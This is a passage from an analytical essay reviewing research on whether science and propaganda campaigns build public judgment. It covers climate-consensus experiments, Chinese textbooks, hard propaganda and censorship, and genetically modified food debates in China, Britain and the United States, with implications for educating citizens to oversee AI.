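Pennycook and colleagues then asked people to judge arguments about climate change, the issue on which the parties differed most, in a partisan way. The best reasoners were no more polarized than others, and if anything were less so. They should have been the most polarized if clever people mainly use their intelligence to defend their side, so the result weakens Kahan's explanation. However, people told to be partisan in an online study don't risk losing friends over their answers.

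These findings suggest that polarization is common on a few subjects with strong political or religious meanings and rare elsewhere. They also support teaching better than the older surveys do, because respondents judged claims that the evidence supports or contradicts and could not get full marks by agreeing with everything. But when Pennycook and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on basic science and critical thinking, they assume that the correlation between knowledge and accurate beliefs is at least partly causal. Their experiments did not test this assumption, because they varied people's motives rather than their knowledge.

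### What happens when researchers supply the facts

One of the most studied messages in randomized experiments tells people how many climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to one of three messages. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, another also read that 88 per cent of experts consider it a crisis, and the third read a control message. Beforehand, participants estimated the consensus at about 85 per cent on average.

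The table gives the effect of the first message compared with the control, in standard deviations, and the range of values the data reasonably allow.

| Outcome | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that human activity is the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
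| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The message corrected participants' perceptions of the fact it stated. It changed related beliefs much less, and there was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. Two earlier meta-analyses had similarly found smaller effects on beliefs than on perceptions, and one of them also found no effect on policy support. Adding the statement about a crisis did not change these results, perhaps because participants already estimated that figure almost correctly.

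The message did not backfire. Conservatives and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, largely because they had started further from the true figure. This is consistent with Kahan's survey, since people can accept what scientists think without changing their politics, but it shows that a plain fact can persuade even the people least inclined to accept it.

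The participants were volunteers, recruited largely through social media, and 68 per cent had a university degree. The researchers think this sample may have hidden larger effects among people who know less about the subject. They add that a tiny effect can be worthwhile if a short message reaches millions. That is fair for belief in climate change, but the message may not affect policy support at all.

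A consensus message also asks people to take scientists' word for something. Participants came away with a more accurate figure, but the experiment included no false claim of consensus, so it couldn't show whether they got better at recognizing one.

Evidence sometimes pushes people further towards the view they already held. *Contested science*, which used evidence on climate change and nanotechnology, found that this happened less often to people who could tell when they had misread the evidence. This suggests that lessons should give learners practice in noticing their own mistakes.

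Two other experiments come closer to testing the skills that oversight requires. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read scientific claims that someone disputed. On average they gave the objection less weight if the objector had a vested interest or lacked relevant expertise, as a careful citizen should. But only the more scientifically literate participants made these distinctions. The experiment randomly varied the kind of objector but not participants' scientific literacy, so it cannot show that science lessons would teach people to make these distinctions.

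*Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by "Survey Methods 101"* tested the effect of teaching some participants how opinion polls work and later showing them polls of high or low quality. The lesson led better-educated and more scientifically literate people to rate the bad polls lower without becoming harsher on the good ones, whether or not a poll's result suited their existing views. People with less education or scientific knowledge gained much less. A national programme that taught everyone the same short lesson could therefore raise the public's average discernment while leaving those who began with the least knowledge further behind.

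## How can a campaign win acceptance without improving judgment?

A sponsor can raise approval of a technology by teaching only true facts. Suppose independent testers publish ten findings about a hospital's AI system, six favourable and four unfavourable, and a ministry teaches pupils only the favourable six. The pupils will answer every question on the lesson correctly and will probably think better of the system. But they will be no better at telling it from a worse one, because the ministry could have made an equally favourable lesson about a system with only three favourable findings.

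The simplest method is to choose which facts to present. A sponsor can also present benefits as knowledge and risks as misunderstanding, repeat a message until it feels familiar, deliver it through schools and scientists people already trust, reward officials for high approval figures, and hide rival sources. The best evidence on several of these methods comes from political teaching and news in China.

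### Choosing the facts and the labels

Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools, province by province. Pupils who entered school a year apart in the same province could study entirely different books, and each group took a college entrance exam that matched its own. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered switch as a natural experiment. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had grown up in 29 provinces. They compared the gap in attitudes between neighbouring year groups where the books had changed with the gap between the same year groups where they had not. Attitudes showed almost no trend before the switch and jumped with the first class to use the new books.

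The government had published its aims, so the team could check the results against them. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribes less necessary, rated China as more democratic, and were more doubtful about unrestricted markets. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation. For each question, the team also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who adopted the government's preferred view because of the books, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median was 8 per cent, and the rate was above 20 per cent for more than a quarter of the questions. An earlier estimate of Fox News's persuasion rate was 3 to 8 per cent.

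The survey did not record how common bribes were, so it cannot show directly whether the students had become better judges of officials. However, pupils one year apart in the same province dealt with the same police and doctors but formed different ideas of how often one has to bribe them. The new passage on the government's authority that Cantoni and colleagues quote assures students that a government with authority "must be a government under the rule of law", but gives no evidence. It is hard to see how that would help anyone tell an honest police station from a corrupt one. The books had not simply made students more trusting, since their trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organizations and people in general did not change.

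The students did learn some facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and local People's Congresses. An evaluator who tested only knowledge would have correctly recorded an improvement. Cantoni and colleagues cannot separate the effect of this information from that of the slant around it, so part of the change in attitudes may have been ordinary learning.

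A campaign can shape opinion through labels as much as through facts. A new section of the textbook divided political participation into "orderly" and "disorderly", and any participation without the Communist Party's leadership counted as disorderly. Pupils learned this judgment along with the terms. A worksheet on AI could do the same by listing "AI saves time" under facts and "AI may cost people their jobs" under misconceptions. The deficit model makes this sorting look natural because it assumes that doubt is an error.

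The reform failed to change students' views on the environment, the topic closest to science and technology. Students whose textbooks told them to consume "green" were slightly less inclined to put the environment first, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that the books gave the subject little emphasis and that students saw it as a rival to economic growth. A few pages urging green consumption were apparently not enough when the rest of the curriculum worked against them.

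Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. The team later persuaded 347 students who had ignored it to fill in a paper version, and the effects pointed in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. This is limited support, because chance alone would give about 6. But the effects on trust in officials and on bribery, which matter most here, were similar in size in both surveys. Some students may also have given the answers they thought safe, though 65 per cent were willing to rate their trust in local government at 3 or below on a scale of 1 to 5.

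### Trust in the sponsor

Chinese students know that the Party approves their politics textbooks, so it is a little surprising that the books persuaded them at all. A simple calculation shows what knowing the sponsor ought to change. Let *a* be the chance that a sponsor calls a system safe when it is safe, and *b* the chance that the sponsor calls it safe when it is not. After hearing "this is safe", a sensible listener should update as follows:

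odds that it is safe, after = odds before × (a / b)

Take a listener who starts at even odds. Suppose a strict regulator approves 95 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. The ratio is 9.5, and the listener should now be about 90 per cent confident. A promoter who praises every safe system and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones has a ratio of only 1.1, which should move the listener from 50 to 53 per cent. The two could use identical words. (These figures are invented.)

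Campaigns can win acceptance without improving judgment when people respond to a promoter as they would to the regulator, so a sponsor gains from borrowing someone else's authority. Pupils have learned from years of lessons that their teachers are usually right about fractions and rivers, and they may give the same credit to a ministry's leaflet on AI that a teacher reads out. The teacher's authority makes the leaflet more persuasive but no more reliable. The State Council, China's cabinet, evidently valued schools as a channel, since its 2004 memo on the moral education of the young described them as the main one. In their study of textbooks, Cantoni and colleagues think that long exposure and the pliability of young people may explain why textbooks persuade more than television does, but their design cannot separate these explanations from the authority of the classroom.

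The Cumbrian sheep farmers did take the sponsor into account, and Wynne thinks that people generally do. He argues that their trust in scientific institutions depends on their social relationships and on the identities they feel the knowledge affects. The formula leaves identity out. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* accepted that the scientists had blundered, but questioned whether it helps to describe the two sides as defending their social identities. The reviewer has a point if only the farmers' distrust needs explaining, because people who have watched a source make repeated errors have reason enough to discount it.

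The formula also assumes that the sponsor is answering the listener's question. In a reply to critics, Wynne (2008) again separates disputes over expertise from disputes over the public's own concerns. For example, a laboratory that is entirely reliable on whether a crop is poisonous may be no help to someone who wants to know who will own the seed.

Lost trust also seems hard to win back. According to UC Merced's *Study: In China, Misinformation Skews Views of Government*, which summarizes work by the political scientist Haifeng Huang, rumours against the government reduced people's trust in it, and official rebuttals typically restored little of that trust.

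### Repetition and the show of strength

Psychologists have found in many laboratory experiments that people rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true. Repeating a sponsor's claims would therefore make people more willing to accept them without making people better at telling true claims from false ones.

Outside the laboratory, heavy repetition may discourage dissent without persuading people. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Huang studied the compulsory political education courses at a Chinese university. Only 8 per cent of the students said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that the courses signal power, because a state able to make everyone sit through lectures that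 nobody likes must be strong. A blogger who reviewed the paper compared the courses to Trajan's Column in Rome, which shows passers-by that Trajan was powerful even though the carvings of his conquest of Dacia are too high to make out from the ground beyond the first two turns.

The blogger also wondered whether more capable students might simply judge the government's strength more accurately. Huang's analysis partly addresses this by comparing students of similar academic standing. But nobody assigned the students to pay attention, and those who did may already have been more cautious.

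The university courses and the textbook reform both involved compulsory politics lessons, but only the textbooks improved opinion of the government. These results seem contradictory, but the studies made different comparisons. Huang compared students who had absorbed different amounts of one course, while Cantoni and colleagues compared students who had used different books. School pupils are also younger, and their books prepared them for an exam that largely decides where they can go to university. The textbook study is stronger evidence of how content affects attitudes, because province and year of entry determined which book a pupil got.

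In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang tested the signalling theory directly with an experiment. "Hard" propaganda means crude, heavy-handed messages. In April 2016 he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing website and randomly assigned them to see one of three real state messages or none. One was a poem idolizing Xi Jinping, by an editor at the official news agency. Another was an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had criticized the government. The third was a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with a state television gala that Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed.

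Taken together, the messages lowered people's opinion of the country and its government by 0.19 on an index with a range of five points, and their willingness to join a protest by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gala report, the blandest of the three, did not significantly change opinions, and its effect on willingness to protest (0.06) was significant only at the 10 per cent level. These changes were small and were measured immediately after a single message. But participants may have seen the messages before, which would have weakened the effects.

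Hard propaganda of this kind wins acceptance only in the sense that people keep quiet. An official who judges a campaign by the number of complaints or demonstrations can't distinguish that quiet from approval. The quiet also may not last. Yang and Zhu argue in *Twisted tongue* that official slogans can give citizens a legitimate language for resisting local authorities, which would limit the slogans' power to deter protest.

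The evidence is divided on whether entertaining messages work better. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, found that emotional videos, of the kind found in television dramas and viral posts, shifted nationalist attitudes, and that the shift was still visible five to seven days later. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, ran two large randomized experiments and found that entertaining propaganda improved neither political knowledge nor emotional attachment to the government, and that it put off serious readers. The two results are compatible if emotional videos arouse feelings about the nation that don't carry over to the people who govern it. Neither result suggests that entertainment makes the public better informed.

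### Keeping rival sources out of sight

A listener can judge a sponsor's reliability only by comparing its claims with something else. The obvious way to prevent this is to block the alternatives, as China does with many foreign news websites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when the block is removed.

Researchers recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and excluded 331 who already used tools to bypass China's internet censorship. They gave a randomly chosen two thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to the open internet. Only 55 per cent activated it, whereas 86 per cent of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated theirs. Among those who used the access regularly, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news.

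Chen and Yang had also randomly chosen some students for four months of encouragement. Newsletters describing foreign news sites had little effect. Then the students received four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among those who had activated the tool, and it stayed well above zero after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23 per cent of the students given both access and encouragement paid to renew their subscription. Fear is a poor explanation for the earlier lack of interest, because a $2.50 prize would hardly overcome it. The students seem to have assumed that foreign news had little to add.

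By the final survey, the students with access and encouragement could answer, on average, 0.9 more of seven questions about recent censored events. They did no better on events that the domestic media had covered. They also recognized more real protest movements, and almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had invented. This small test of discernment suggests that the students had learned about real events and weren't just saying yes more often. Their trust in the central government fell by 1.6 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

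Their judgment did not improve on every measure. The researchers paid students for accurate forecasts, and those newly exposed to uncensored news expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at 3,046, 317 points below the control group's forecast. It closed at 3,307, so the newly exposed students missed by about 261 points and the control group by about 56. Their forecasts of American growth also moved further from the truth, though they were about as confident as before. Chen and Yang warn that these students were becoming more like existing users of the open internet, not necessarily more accurate. Readers who add one foreign newspaper to censored news learn facts they were missing, but may also adopt that newspaper's outlook.

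The sample was students at two universities, and 24 per cent had dropped out by the end. Self-censorship seems to have been a minor problem, at least at the start. When the researchers asked directly, 68.9 per cent declined to say that they completely trusted the central government, compared with 69.7 per cent when the researchers used a method that hid individual answers.

The students' indifference matters more for AI than the blocking does. Few democracies would hide the audit of a government AI system from the whole country, but publishing it will change very little if a sponsor's lessons leave people thinking audits are uninteresting. The Beijing study also shows that a modest prize can overcome this indifference. A course that made pupils find and use one critical report might do more for oversight than a website with a hundred of them. The knowledge would spread only slowly by itself,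 since the roommate of an informed student was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to correctly answer a quiz question on the same event.

### Rewarding officials for approval

None of these experiments tested what happens when officials' careers depend on approval figures. An official in that position would probably pick the cheerful lesson over the useful one, even without intending to deceive.

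The textbook reform offers some indirect support. It was supposed to change teaching as well as content, with more discussion and less memorization, but when Cantoni and colleagues asked students about their lessons, they found no measurable change in teaching. The usual explanation in China is that everyone still had an incentive to focus on the entrance exam. So the part of the reform that might have improved pupils' judgment failed, while the part that promoted the government's views went ahead and was tested on the exam. The same could easily happen with an AI curriculum if ministers reward schools for pupils' enthusiasm or exam scores and nobody measures how well pupils question an AI system.

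Huang speculates that campaigns also go wrong because officials used to old-fashioned methods may find crude slogans easier to produce than persuasive material. His explanation fits the common sight of an official campaign that continues even though it persuades nobody.

### When approval follows from good reasons

Distrusting whatever a state teaches would be a mistake. People rarely test their own tap water. One competent laboratory can do that for millions of households, and a citizen who relies on it saves effort and is usually better informed than one who insists on checking everything personally. If the state resembles the strict regulator in the example above, its word is probably the easiest accurate information to get, and accepting it is warranted. Cantoni and colleagues also see possible benefits in their results, since schools that can teach deference can also teach civic values,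 and shared beliefs may reduce friction and help people coordinate. The researchers add, however, that the norms may mostly benefit the elite who choose them.

Some evidence suggests that audiences respond to good reasons. *Political context and citizen information* (2019), a survey experiment with Chinese internet users, found that propaganda did not persuade the average participant. It did persuade politically well-informed participants on subjects where the message matched reality, such as the economy and the campaign against corruption. On this evidence, knowledge made people more open to true official claims, which is close to what Bodmer's group hoped science education would do. The finding calls for caution because Chinese citizens get much of their information about the economy and corruption from state-controlled outlets.

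Even when the state's record warrants acceptance, the audience may not notice if that record gets worse. The students in Beijing revised their trust only after somebody paid them to read other reports.

### From politics to technology

The studies cited here measured the effects of selected textbook content, a blocked internet and hard propaganda only on political attitudes. The environmental lessons, the closest topic to technology, did not have the effect the government wanted. The repetition effect is more general, because psychologists usually demonstrate it with trivia. Wynne's evidence about trust in the sponsor does concern technology, but it comes from a case study, not an experiment. Japan's long nuclear publicity effort and the aim of public acceptance in Chinese popularization law suggest that sponsors expect such methods to work on technology too, but their expectation is not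 evidence that the methods work.

Hard propaganda probably transfers worst to AI. In Huang's theory, people keep quiet because a failed protest brings punishment, so a campaign for AI in a country that tolerates protest would irritate people without silencing them. Selected content may transfer better, at least for systems that people can't observe. A pupil who uses a chatbot every day can tell that a lesson was too rosy the first time the chatbot invents a reference. Hardly anyone sees the software that ranks benefit claims or job applications, so a textbook may be the only description of it a citizen ever gets.

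## What did campaigns on genetically modified food achieve?

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Shoppers can't see or taste the change, so they mostly rely on what others tell them. Four governments responded differently. China ran a campaign to win people over, Britain held a public debate before deciding, the United States Congress paid for consumer education, and the state of Vermont required labels.

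Some acceptance of GM food would be warranted. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier for human health than conventionally bred ones. Someone who expects approved GM corn to be poisonous is therefore probably wrong. But the finding does not settle who should control the seed, whether inspectors keep unapproved varieties out of shops, or whether the next crop will be as safe. Good teaching would reduce the fear of poisoning without discouraging these questions.

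### China before its campaign

In 2009 China's agriculture ministry certified GM rice as safe. According to *Does China have a public debate on genetically modified organisms?* (Jin, Schaub and colleagues, 2022), the ministry took about five years to publish the results of the safety tests, and the public did not know who sat on the committee that approved the rice or what criteria it had used. Greenpeace had already found GM rice in 19 of 25 samples from Hubei province in 2005, when nobody was allowed to sell it, and found it again in supermarkets there in 2014.

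In 2012, a scandal broke over Golden Rice, which contains added beta-carotene that the body turns into vitamin A. Chinese and American researchers had fed it to 25 primary school pupils in Hunan province without their parents' permission, according to Dialogue Earth's *GM rice tastings*. The researchers had described the rice as containing beta-carotene without saying it was genetically modified. The three team members based in China lost their posts, and the families received compensation.

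People could reasonably conclude from this that officials did not enforce their own rules and that some scientists would mislead the families of children they experimented on. None of it was evidence that GM rice is harmful.

Chinese opinion had begun to turn against GM food before the scandal. *Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology* compares surveys from 2007–08 and 2010. Support for GM food fell from 21.9 to 18.1 per cent and opposition rose from 26.2 to 32.1 per cent. The share who said they would follow the government's recommendation nearly halved, from 28.2 to 15.2 per cent. The share who knew nothing about GM food fell from 19.8 to 6.0 per cent, so awareness of the technology and doubt about it both rose. The paper concludes that most Chinese consumers would accept GM food, but it reaches a majority only by counting everyone who did not object, including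 the third who were undecided.

Cui and Shoemaker (2018), in *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*, collected 16 earlier surveys and added their own from 2016. This table shows seven of the 17.

| Survey | Respondents | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Support ÷ oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, five provinces | 1,005 | 57.0 | 11.0 | 5.18 |
| 2011, Chengdu | 1,000 | 34.0 | 24.3 | 1.40 |
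| 2012, Chengdu | 291 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 0.79 |
| 2013, 15 provinces | 952 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 |
| 2014, Chengdu | 200 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 0.73 |
| 2014, Anhui province | 361 | 10.2 | 50.1 | 0.20 |
| 2016, all provinces | 2,063 | 11.9 | 41.4 | 0.29 |

The surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people, so the fall from 5.18 to 0.29 is only a rough guide. Even the three surveys from Chengdu are hard to compare, because support there was slightly higher in 2014 than in 2011 and the ratio fell only because far fewer people were neutral. Still, nearly every ratio up to 2011 was above 1 and every later one was below it, so most of the decline came before the government's main effort to reverse it. Cui and Shoemaker describe their own ratio as the lowest, but the one from Anhui was lower.

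### Tastings, television and a provincial ban

Scientists and science writers were the first to try to win public support. In the summer of 2013, more than a thousand people in several Chinese cities ate GM rice at tasting events. A researcher at the university that had developed the rice helped to start the events with the editor of a website promoting GM technology. The editor told reporters that winning over public opinion was the only way to get permission for commercial planting. The tastings could show people that GM rice tastes like ordinary rice and that the organizers were willing to eat it, but not whether it affects health in the long term, which was what the public worried about.

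The ministry followed in 2014 with a campaign on television, in newspapers and online. The Reuters journalist Dominique Patton reported in *China launches media campaign to back genetically modified crops* that the campaign's stated aim was to create a social atmosphere "beneficial for the healthy development of the genetically-modified industry". In January 2015 the ministry asked local governments to crack down on advertisements hinting that food without GM ingredients was safer. The same year, the central government's main annual policy document on farming called for the first time for popularizing the science of GM crops.

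Cui and Shoemaker surveyed 2,063 people in 2016, about two years into the campaign, and found that 11.9 per cent supported GM food, 41.4 per cent opposed it and 46.7 per cent were neutral. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The respondents came from every province but were not a random sample. They were attending Cui's course on investment and finance, and nearly three quarters had a degree, though most adults in the country do not.

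The survey's low figures for trust are hard to interpret because its answers did not separate trust from other opinions. The ministry had stated that 20 years of cultivation had produced no evidence of harm. Only 11.7 per cent of respondents called this an "authoritative interpretation", and 10.9 per cent accused the ministry of hiding the truth. The other 77.4 per cent chose the answer that a lack of evidence now does not rule out evidence later, which somebody who trusts the ministry could also say. On a separate question, 23.2 per cent believed the biologists who support GM food, but that answer also said that society should promote knowledge of it, so respondents could not choose to trust the biologists without also endorsing the campaign. The answer for distrusting them mentioned conflicts of interest.

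People who said they knew a lot about the science were more likely to support GM food, though the correlation was only about 0.2. But opposition rose with education, from 30.8 per cent of those who had stopped at high school to 43.5 per cent of college graduates and 47.8 per cent of people with postgraduate education. Support was a little higher among science graduates (14.1 per cent) than among liberal arts graduates (7.5 per cent).

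Few people had the facts they needed to check on the government. When Cui and Shoemaker asked which of seven crops China allowed farmers to grow in GM form, 1.2 per cent correctly chose cotton and papaya, compared with the roughly 0.8 per cent expected if respondents had tossed a coin for each crop. Respondents did better on rumours. More than half rejected the idea that patriots should oppose GM food because it might be an American biological weapon, and 43.8 per cent knew that ordinary hybrid rice is not genetically modified. Half wanted to know whether GM companies influenced the government, and nearly half wanted to know how the government approved crops. The campaign was not designed to provide this information.

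In December 2016 Heilongjiang, China's biggest soybean-growing province, banned the growing, processing and sale of GM crops and food. The province had a commercial motive as well as public opposition to respond to. Cheap imported GM soybeans had closed many of its processing plants, and mills elsewhere in China would pay over 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne for its conventional beans. Provincial officials had also encouraged the fear that GM food was unsafe, while newspapers controlled by the central government attacked the ban. Both levels of government had interests in the dispute, and neither showed citizens how to weigh the evidence.

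Jin and colleagues followed the argument on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, from 2013 to 2020. They coded 778 posts that took a clear side, and 632 opposed GM crops. After the central government announced its support in 2016, newspapers and broadcasters stopped posting against GM crops, and from 2018 more of them and more businesses posted in favour. The public mostly did not follow, and opponents outnumbered supporters in every year. Jin and colleagues looked only at the most popular discussions and left out neutral posts, so the proportions are a poor measure of public opinion as a whole. The results are better evidence of how state-controlled media respond when policy changes, though journalists who stopped publishing doubts may still have had them.

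### Has Chinese opinion moved since?

In *Information sources and consumer attitudes toward genetically modified food in China*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) infer that the campaign reduced rumours and that official efforts to "manage and surveil" new media succeeded. Their evidence is a 2020 national survey of city dwellers, in which people who relied on new media had the same attitudes to GM food as those who relied on traditional media. A single survey cannot show that rumours declined, and the two groups might also have agreed because rumours had spread to both. The state programme for developing GM varieties partly funded the research. Ding and colleagues also found that people who had learned about GM food mainly at school had more positive attitudes to it. That fits the evidence on Chinese politics textbooks, but these people are probably also younger, so age may explain the difference.

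Chinese officials seem more willing to express support for GM technology than to buy GM food. *Similarities and differences with the 'general public'* (2023) reports a 2022 survey of 3,018 Chinese civil servants, whose attitude to GM technology averaged 7.56 on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 16.3 per cent said they would actively buy GM products, not much more than the 11.5 per cent in an earlier survey of the general public. Provincial agriculture departments helped to distribute the questionnaire, so some respondents may have been reluctant to disagree with policy. The paper also describes the officials as leaning towards conspiracy theories because they averaged 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. This treats 2.5 as the midpoint, but the midpoint is 3, so the officials leaned slightly away from conspiracy theories.

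In the newest study of public attitudes, *Scientific, social, ecological rationality and public attitudes toward genetically modified food*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) surveyed 1,020 people in Shanghai, Wuhan and Chengdu. Attitudes averaged 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, on the negative side of the midpoint of 4. Unlike in 2016, better-educated people were more favourable, with averages rising from 3.08 for people with no more than a high school education to 3.58 for those with a master's degree or more, which is still below the midpoint. The campaign may have persuaded graduates, or the difference from 2016 may come from sampling shoppers and residents instead of people on a finance course.

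These figures don't show whether people became better judges of GM food. One of Li and colleagues' questions on risk asked whether GM food may be toxic and cause cancer, for which there is no good evidence in the case of approved crops. Another asked whether other countries might gain control of the seed market, which is a reasonable concern. Agreeing with either statement raised the same score for perceived risk, so a fall in that score wouldn't show whether people had dropped a mistaken belief or stopped worrying about control of the seed market.

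Li and colleagues also found that favourable attitudes correlated much more strongly with trust in the regulators (0.44) than with a scientific way of thinking about risk (0.10). In *Beyond risk-benefit perceptions*, Zhang, Chen and Jin (2026) report that support in a national Chinese survey depended partly on what people thought the majority believed, what those close to them believed, and whether they thought the government could control the technology. A sponsor could therefore raise approval by making GM food look popular, without informing people about the crop.

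The Chinese government went ahead with GM crops although the public was still sceptical. In December 2023 it licensed 26 companies to produce and sell GM corn and soybean seed in specific provinces (The Star, *China approves seed firms for GMO corn and soybeans*, 2023). It approved 27 corn and 14 soybean varieties that month, according to Asia Society's *China's Genetically Modified Dilemma* (2024). In 2025 farmers were on course to plant up to 3.3 million hectares of GM corn, about 7 per cent of China's corn area (Chu and Cao, *China ramps up GM corn planting*, 2025).

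Chu and Cao also report that, according to people in the industry, the first GM corn trials, in 2022 and 2023, yielded 10 to 20 per cent less than expected in some regions, and that the results have not been made public. This repeats the mistake of the rice certificates. The campaign told people for years that GM crops yield more, and farmers deciding whether to buy the seed needed to know where that was untrue. After a decade of publicity, there is little sign that ordinary people have become more accepting of GM food and no good measure of their discernment, and the state still decides which results they can see.

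### Britain asks the public first

In 2003 the British government, by contrast, paid for a national debate before deciding whether to allow farmers to grow GM crops commercially. Its biotechnology commission had recommended the debate, which was called *GM Nation?*. An independent board under the commission's chairman, the lawyer Malcolm Grant, ran it with a budget of about £500,000. To prevent officials and experts from setting the agenda, the organizers first held nine workshops, at which mostly ordinary people said what they wanted to discuss. About 675 public meetings followed over six weeks that summer, and the board received about 37,000 feedback forms.

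The people who came to the meetings and filled in the forms had chosen to do so, and many were already committed opponents. On more than half of the forms, respondents said that GM crops should never be grown in Britain. The board had expected this problem, so as a check it recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, and in the fortnight between meetings its members read about GM crops and discussed them with whomever they liked.

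These groups were less hostile at first than the people at the meetings, but their views moved closer together. According to the board's report, members became more willing to see some benefits, especially for medicine and for poor countries, but their doubts about growing and eating GM crops in Britain grew stronger. The more they learned, the more convinced they were that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health, whereas the deficit model predicts that people's doubts shrink as they learn more.

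An independent evaluation led by the sociologist Tom Horlick-Jones found that the debate had overstated how strongly the public opposed GM food. In a separate representative survey, a little over a third of people opposed it and roughly one in eight supported it, while the largest group did neither. The debate and the survey both found general unease and distrust of government and companies, so the board was right about the public's mood but exaggerated its certainty. The ten groups were a better idea than the open meetings, but they had 77 participants and no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from learning and how much from knowing that they were part of a controversial national event.

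The groups began to distinguish one use of the technology from another, which suggests that their judgement improved in at least that respect. On health, though, they may have moved away from the evidence. A scientific review that the government commissioned alongside the debate judged the risk to human health from existing GM crops to be very low, but it appeared a few days after the debate closed, so nobody at the meetings could use it.

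Learning more about GM food does not always harden doubt. Cui and Shoemaker describe a televised American debate in December 2014, in which experts argued on each side. Before it, 32 per cent of the audience were in favour of GM food and 30 per cent against. After 100 minutes, 60 per cent were in favour and 31 per cent against, with nearly all of the movement coming from people who had been undecided. Cui and Shoemaker take this as a reason to promote the benefits of biotech crops. But the audience heard both sides, so the result is not evidence about one-sided promotion. The shift might equally have happened because the pro-GM speakers were better debaters that night.

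Britain's debate gave the public only a weak way to influence policy, since ministers had promised to take its findings into account but not to follow them. In March 2004 they refused a general ban and offered conditional approval to one herbicide-resistant maize. They opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had found that growing them harmed wildlife. Bayer, which made the maize, withdrew it weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and British farmers did not go on to grow GM crops commercially. It is hard to say how much of this the debate caused, since supermarkets had already turned against GM ingredients. But British citizens, who discussed whether to grow the crops while the decision was still open, had more influence than Chinese television viewers did.

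### American lessons and labels

In 2017 the US Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, to educate consumers about agricultural biotechnology, and provided $3 million. Food and farming groups had lobbied for the money to counter what they saw as misinformation. Nita Lowey, a Democratic congresswoman who tried to redirect the money, objected that it was not the FDA's job to persuade Americans that GM food is safe. The FDA launched the resulting campaign, *Feed Your Mind*, in 2020 with the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. It consists of a website, fact sheets, videos and materials for teachers and dietitians.

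The programme reassures people that GM foods are as safe as others, but it also informs them by listing the GM crops on the American market and explaining which agency checks what. Hardly anyone in the Chinese survey knew facts of this kind. There was also a gap in Americans' knowledge. In a 2016 survey by the University of Pennsylvania, which Cui and Shoemaker cite, only 22 per cent of Americans agreed that scientists had found no risks to human health from eating GM food, and 48 per cent disagreed.

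No published trial seems to have tested whether *Feed Your Mind* changed any of this, or made people better at telling true statements about GM food from false ones. Congress therefore cannot know whether the money it spent improved public understanding, increased approval of GM food, or did neither.

From July 2016, Vermont required makers of GM food to label it, but the state did not try to teach the public about the technology. Many companies and scientists had predicted that people would read such a label as a warning, and Congress overrode the law within weeks by passing a national standard. Many of the labels stayed on the shelves, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after the labels appeared, opposition to GM food fell by 19 per cent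 in Vermont relative to the rest of the country.

Kolodinsky and Lusk think the labels gave people a sense of control, which made the food less frightening. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Shoppers may also have worried less after learning that familiar soup already contained GM corn. It is also hard to generalize from one state, because anything else that changed attitudes in Vermont that year would look like an effect of the labels.

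China's experience gives more reason for caution, because opposition to GM food grew there despite mandatory labels. The country has required them on 17 kinds of GM product since 2002, the year when support was highest. About 60 per cent of people surveyed there in 2015 and 2016 did not know that the food they usually bought contained GM ingredients, and only 42 per cent of consumers trusted the government's management of the labels. Labels are unlikely to give people a sense of control if people do not notice or believe them. Chinese consumers who knew they were eating GM food were more likely to accept food labelled as GM. This is consistent with the Vermont result, but people who did not mind GM food may have had less reason to avoid finding out.

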